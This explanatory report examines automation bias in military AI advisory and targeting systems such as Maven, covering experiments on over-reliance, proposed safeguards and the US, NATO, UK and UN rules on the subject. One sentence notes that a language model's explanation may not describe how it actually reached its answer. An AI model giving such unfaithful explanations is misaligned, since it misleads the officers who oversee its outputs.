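- In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study with 572 participants, some discussed how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, while others decided alone. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they gave. Giving to charity is far from a military crisis, and people may already have firm views about it.
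- NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about the Arctic in which people from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. NSI, an institute at George Mason University, concluded that AI could put real pressure on human decision-makers, but here the AI was their opponent and not their adviser.
- CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports randomised crisis games from 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games tested how players reacted to a rival's use of AI.

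The charity result is mildly reassuring because it shows that people can like a model's advice without following it. But the participants already knew their options. In a headquarters, a model may influence a decision earlier, when it drafts the options. Slovic and Lin (2026) worry in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify people's blind spots and speed up escalation in a crisis.

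Suppose a model drafts three responses to the rocket in the harbour. If each draft has a 30% chance of involving force, all three will do so about 3% of the time. If the chance is 60%, this rises to about 22%. In those cases, the commander could reject the most violent draft, choose the mildest and still order an attack, without having seen a proposal to send a warning.

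## What reduces over-reliance, and what do the rules require?

In experiments, people follow a system's wrong advice less often when they have to do some checking themselves, can see its confidence level for the case at hand, or have watched it fail in training. Explaining the system's reasoning often does not help. Most other safeguards are recommendations whose effect on military staffs is unproven. The rules require few of these measures, and the main US policy on autonomy does not cover advisory software.

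The right safeguard depends on how a person over-relies on the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* defines weak automation bias as following a machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to find, and strong automation bias as following it despite knowing about such evidence. Suppose an AI system labels a warehouse "rocket store". An officer who approves a strike without opening that morning's video shows the weak form. Playing the video beside the approval button could prevent that mistake, but it would do little to stop an officer who has already seen children at the door and still trusts the label.

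### Deciding before seeing the advice

Officers who write down their own identification, such as "probably a milk tanker", before the software's label appears can then compare the two. If they see the label first, they may look at the picture only for signs that the label is right.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI, and tried three designs that made people think before accepting its suggestion, including one that asked for a decision first. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so tired officers might well type in anything to get past such a screen.

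Answering before seeing the advice also has a limited effect. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and the civilians still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time.

It also takes time, and it works poorly when the software chooses what people look at. If an officer sees only vehicles that the software has flagged, the officer can infer how it classified them even with the label hidden. Mixing in some vehicles that it did not flag would help, but officers would have more pictures to check. For the landing, the staff could sketch one plan of its own before opening the software's ten, which might take an afternoon out of nine days. The headquarters would also gain a record of who was right when officers and software disagreed, which it needs to tell whether its officers defer too much or too little.

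### Showing how often the system is wrong

A single accuracy figure can mislead people about how well a system works in particular conditions. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). An officer who knew only the 60% figure would have expected Maven to be twice as accurate in snow as it was.

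In a 2006 study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter examined this problem with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. A computer advised the pilots on how to handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the computer's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a first response that was not working. This evidence is more relevant to a headquarters than most because the participants were experts who had to act quickly.

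The display is only as reliable as the testing behind it. If testers show a detector 100 images of tanks in snow and it gets 30 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. Testing ten kinds of weather and terrain with that level of precision takes 1,000 labelled images, and testers have to repeat the work for each new version of the software. The American goal of fielding new models within 30 days of their release leaves little time for this testing.

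Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained human operators. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't measure how well people perform when using these systems, which is what the result in war depends on. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closer to measuring this, since it would require tests of how people and systems work together in settings with a realistic number of civilians.

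### Showing where a record came from

If the map symbol for the warehouse read "possible rocket store, one source, 2019", an officer would know what to ask next. Hudson argues that precision depends on the quality and age of the data and on whether people have time to challenge the output. The evidence for showing the number of sources and the date on screen comes more from past failures than from experiments.

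One of those failures also suggests that showing the date of the intelligence on a screen is not enough. Just Security writes that, according to the most recent reporting, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, though this remains unconfirmed. If it is true, some of the people involved knew that the data were old, so a clearer display would not have stopped them, but a system that blocked approval until somebody had opened a recent image might have.

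Warnings also lose their effect when there are too many. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are more than a year old. If the system warns about all of them, officers will soon click through the warnings without reading them. If it warns only about old entries within 200 metres of homes, there may be 40 warnings, and staff could look into each one.

### Checking against something else

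The broadest recent review of the research, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covers 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. Romeo and Conti concluded that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them, and they call user engagement "the most feasible and impactful point of intervention". They wrote with fields such as healthcare, law and public administration in mind, and left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

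In July 2026, three House members introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt.

The requirement may not prevent errors, because a source that doesn't use AI can contain the same mistake. A commander who checked Maven's suggestion against the official target database, which had a wrong entry for the Minab school, might have complied with the bill and still struck the school. A better rule would require evidence that does not come from the same record, whether or not AI helped produce it. A satellite image from the week of the strike would count even if software had found it.

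### Why explanations can increase misplaced trust

Many proposals for safer military AI include systems that explain their outputs. Romeo and Conti found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users, but often neither make decisions more accurate nor reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical, demanding or simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI.

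Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, also found that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. They tested this in a board game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. But the explanations saved time and often improved accuracy, so a headquarters might still want them.

Suppose the software explains that it labelled a warehouse a rocket store because the building has wide doors, lorries visit at night and a military road is nearby. These details may be accurate, but they would also be true of a flour depot. The explanation gives the officer three reasons to believe the label and none to doubt it. It sounds like evidence, but it only describes the pattern the software matched. Checking each reason takes more effort than reading a fluent explanation, and an officer who already suspects the warehouse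 will find it especially convincing.

With a language model there is a further problem, because the explanation it writes may not describe how it reached its answer.

A more useful explanation would help the officer find the mistake. It could read, "This label rests on one report from 2019, and no image since then shows a launcher." This is less impressive than a list of features, but the officer can see from it what to check. Romeo and Conti similarly recommend explanations that prompt people to question the advice and verify it independently.

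### Practising with wrong advice

Staff can learn to doubt a system by watching it fail in an exercise, where its mistakes do no harm. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated life-support system that controlled the air in a cabin, with help from a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make occasional mistakes in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but they still did not check everything they should have. The sample was also small.

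Training people about automation bias seems to reduce commission errors but not omission errors, as Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). An officer with this training may question a wrong label on a tractor, yet still overlook a launcher that the software never flagged.

For the port, instructors could give the staff 40 recommendations and make four of them wrong. The proportion matters because officers may learn to reject good advice if the exercise version is wrong once in ten cases and the real system only once in 100. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can damage trust particularly badly, so one dramatic mistake in an exercise could produce algorithm aversion instead of calibrated trust.

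Airports test their X-ray screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. A military headquarters could not safely add false targets to a live queue in the same way, because somebody might strike one.

Most of the military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 would require training in what systems can and cannot do. Just Security points out that none of them describes how the training should deal with automation bias.

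### Limits on approvals, and people whose job is to object

A limit on approvals per hour would stop an officer from working through a list in seconds. This recommendation has not been tested directly in the military, but it would require few officers. In a court filing in June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief stated that Maven, with help from xAI's chatbot Grok, had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. With a limit of six approvals an hour per officer, which allows ten minutes per target, four officers on duty at a time could have handled all of them.

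The limit would do the most harm when many targets appear at once. If 12 launchers leave their barns in the same ten minutes, those four officers may approve only four strikes before the launchers disappear. The limit also can't ensure that officers use the time to think, since an officer may accept the label in the first five seconds and spend the rest of the ten minutes on other work.

Another common suggestion is to assign someone to argue against the recommendation. But simply adding a person may achieve little, because two officers who look at the same red symbol will tend to make the same mistake. Skitka's team found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions from a machine and to miss problems that it did not report.

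An objector would probably need different evidence, enough time to use it and a commander who sometimes listens. The Unit 8200 analyst who found Hamas's plans could not reach such a commander in time. The role can also become a routine in which the objector raises the same doubts every morning and the staff moves on. A headquarters could test whether its objector is useful by planting mistakes in exercises and counting how many are caught with and without one.

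### A second AI system as a check

One AI system can review another's work on every target on a list, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. This review is more useful when the two systems use different data and make different mistakes.

Suppose one system puts 1,000 targets on a list, 50 of them by mistake, and a second system checks the list. The second system catches 90% of mistakes that don't stem from its own data. If none of the 50 do, five remain after the check. But if 40 of them come from false entries in a database that both systems use, the second system will repeat those 40 and catch nine of the other ten, leaving 41.

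Let *E* be the number of mistakes on the list, *s* the share that comes from data both systems use, and *c* the share of the other mistakes that the second system catches. If it catches none of the shared ones, the number left is:

*E* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

With *E* = 50, *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9, this gives 41. A perfect second model (*c* = 1) would lower the figure only to 40. If the existing model had new images and a current list of shelters, *s* would fall to 0.2 and the figure to 14. In this example, a headquarters gains far more from fresh data than from a better model.

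Using a different company's model would not guarantee different mistakes either, since developers train their language models on much of the same text.

The second system also raises false alarms. If it wrongly questions 10% of the 950 correct targets, the staff gets 95 false warnings along with the nine useful ones, and may start to ignore them all. After the Minab strike, Central Command added checks to Maven that use more public information about civilian activity. New data of this kind could make a second check worthwhile.

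### What the rules cover

The table sets out the main texts and whether they apply to software that only advises.

| Text | Operative words | Covers advisory software? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary law of war | "all feasible precautions" to verify targets | Yes, since it covers every attack | Binding |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No, only weapons | Pentagon policy; update ordered in June 2026 |
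| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Train users "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" | Yes | Not legally binding |
| UN weapons talks, draft of May 2025 | "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | No, only autonomous weapons | Provisional text |
| NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Yes | Political commitment |
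| British policy, 2022 and 2024 | Outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Yes | Ministry policy |

The law of war binds commanders regardless of the tools their staff use, but it does not specify which precautions are feasible when software produces a target every three minutes.

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it requires special review for a missile that picks its own target but not for a program that recommends targets to an officer. It also doesn't specify how much time or information a person needs for their judgement to count as "appropriate".

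NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. This overstates what the directive requires, because it allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, provided they pass senior review. The statement also places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command. That makes clear who is to blame for an unlawful strike, but an officer with 20 seconds per target has little time to check whether a strike is lawful.

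The directive's future is uncertain. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that Hegseth's January memorandum had apparently removed the requirement for human judgement, though Axios still described the requirement as existing policy in July. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version. The order does not mention over-reliance, but it calls for an AI curriculum for national-security staff and common testing methods, either of which could address it.

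Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what would protect them if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

The House and the Senate responded differently. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the directive into law (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). This would prevent the Pentagon from quietly weakening the directive, but a law that copies its scope would, like the directive, leave out advisory software.

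The House committee's version of the defence bill would close that gap by extending the policy to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

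The Political Declaration deals more directly with over-reliance on advisory tools than the other international texts do. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can judge each situation. Countries that endorse the declaration promise to provide this training, but the promise is not legally binding.

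The UN clause on automation bias is in a draft from negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. The mandate for those negotiations ran until a treaty review conference in November 2026. The draft is not binding by itself, and because the talks work by consensus, a single state can keep it from becoming law. In June 2026, states also held separate, informal UN exchanges on military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

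NATO adopted six principles with its first AI strategy in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to AI applications in general, so they cover planning tools as well as weapons. The bias mitigation principle concerns unintended bias in AI applications and their data, not automation bias. The reliability principle is more useful against over-reliance because it calls for testing within well-defined uses. A detector that NATO had tested over desert would need new tests before a staff relied on it in the hills above the port. If staff took traceability seriously, they would keep "one source, 2019" attached to the warehouse.

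Britain's rules are somewhat more concrete. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles, one of which requires designers to give people ways to understand a system and its outputs. In November 2024 it added a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which turns the principles into duties for the ministry's own organisations and covers many uses of AI besides weapons. But the research on explanations shows that understanding how a system works does not guarantee that an officer will reject its wrong advice.

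None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of approvals, and none requires officers to record their own judgement first. Just Security finds a similar gap in the Senate bills, which rely on human judgement as the main safeguard without specifying how much time, information and independence it needs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's provision may be the most practical. It would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review, but it would not catch errors the system makes with high confidence.

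### The September hearing and the case for speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They probably spoke at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a House body that examines human rights but does not write laws. The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none spoke for the Pentagon.

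The witnesses' warning is consistent with what happened with Skitka's crews and with the officer in Gaza who spent about 20 seconds on each target. In both cases, people were present and could have objected.

Commanders raise the serious objection that checking also carries risks. Retired general Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can work through huge amounts of data much faster than people. In an article carried by KTVZ, Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, said that AI is rapidly increasing the speed at which commanders have to observe, decide and act. A side that checks everything twice may lose soldiers to a faster opponent. Retired general Bill Bender, once the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but expects that it will be hard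 to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the systems improve.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how many deaths it prevents and how many the delay causes. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 launcher alerts, ten of them false. A six-minute check stops eight of the ten mistaken strikes, but 15 real launchers escape during it. If a mistaken strike kills three civilians on average and an escaped launcher later kills one person, the check prevents 24 deaths and the delay causes 15. If an escaped launcher kills two people, the delay causes 30 deaths and the check does more harm than good. Armed forces could estimate these numbers from their own records, which would greatly improve the argument about speed.

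Care and success can be compatible. Crootof cites research which found that American special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Better intelligence may have caused both improvements, but a good check also produces better intelligence.

Hudson wants a stronger rule that would require the military, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, to stop using the system involved for comparable missions, allow an independent review and explain publicly what happened. But by Hudson's account, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it could stop much of a campaign or push staff back to slower methods with errors of their own. The rule would also give an enemy a reason to invent civilian deaths. A narrower rule might require suspending only the faulty part, such as one detector or one set of records.

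How much a check hinders an operation depends above all on whether the target can get away. Spending an hour finding out who is inside the warehouse would hardly affect the landing, because the warehouse cannot move, but a launcher may be gone in ten minutes. The House bill on AI-generated targets exempts missile defence, where seconds matter, but Axios mentions no exception for a launcher on the move.
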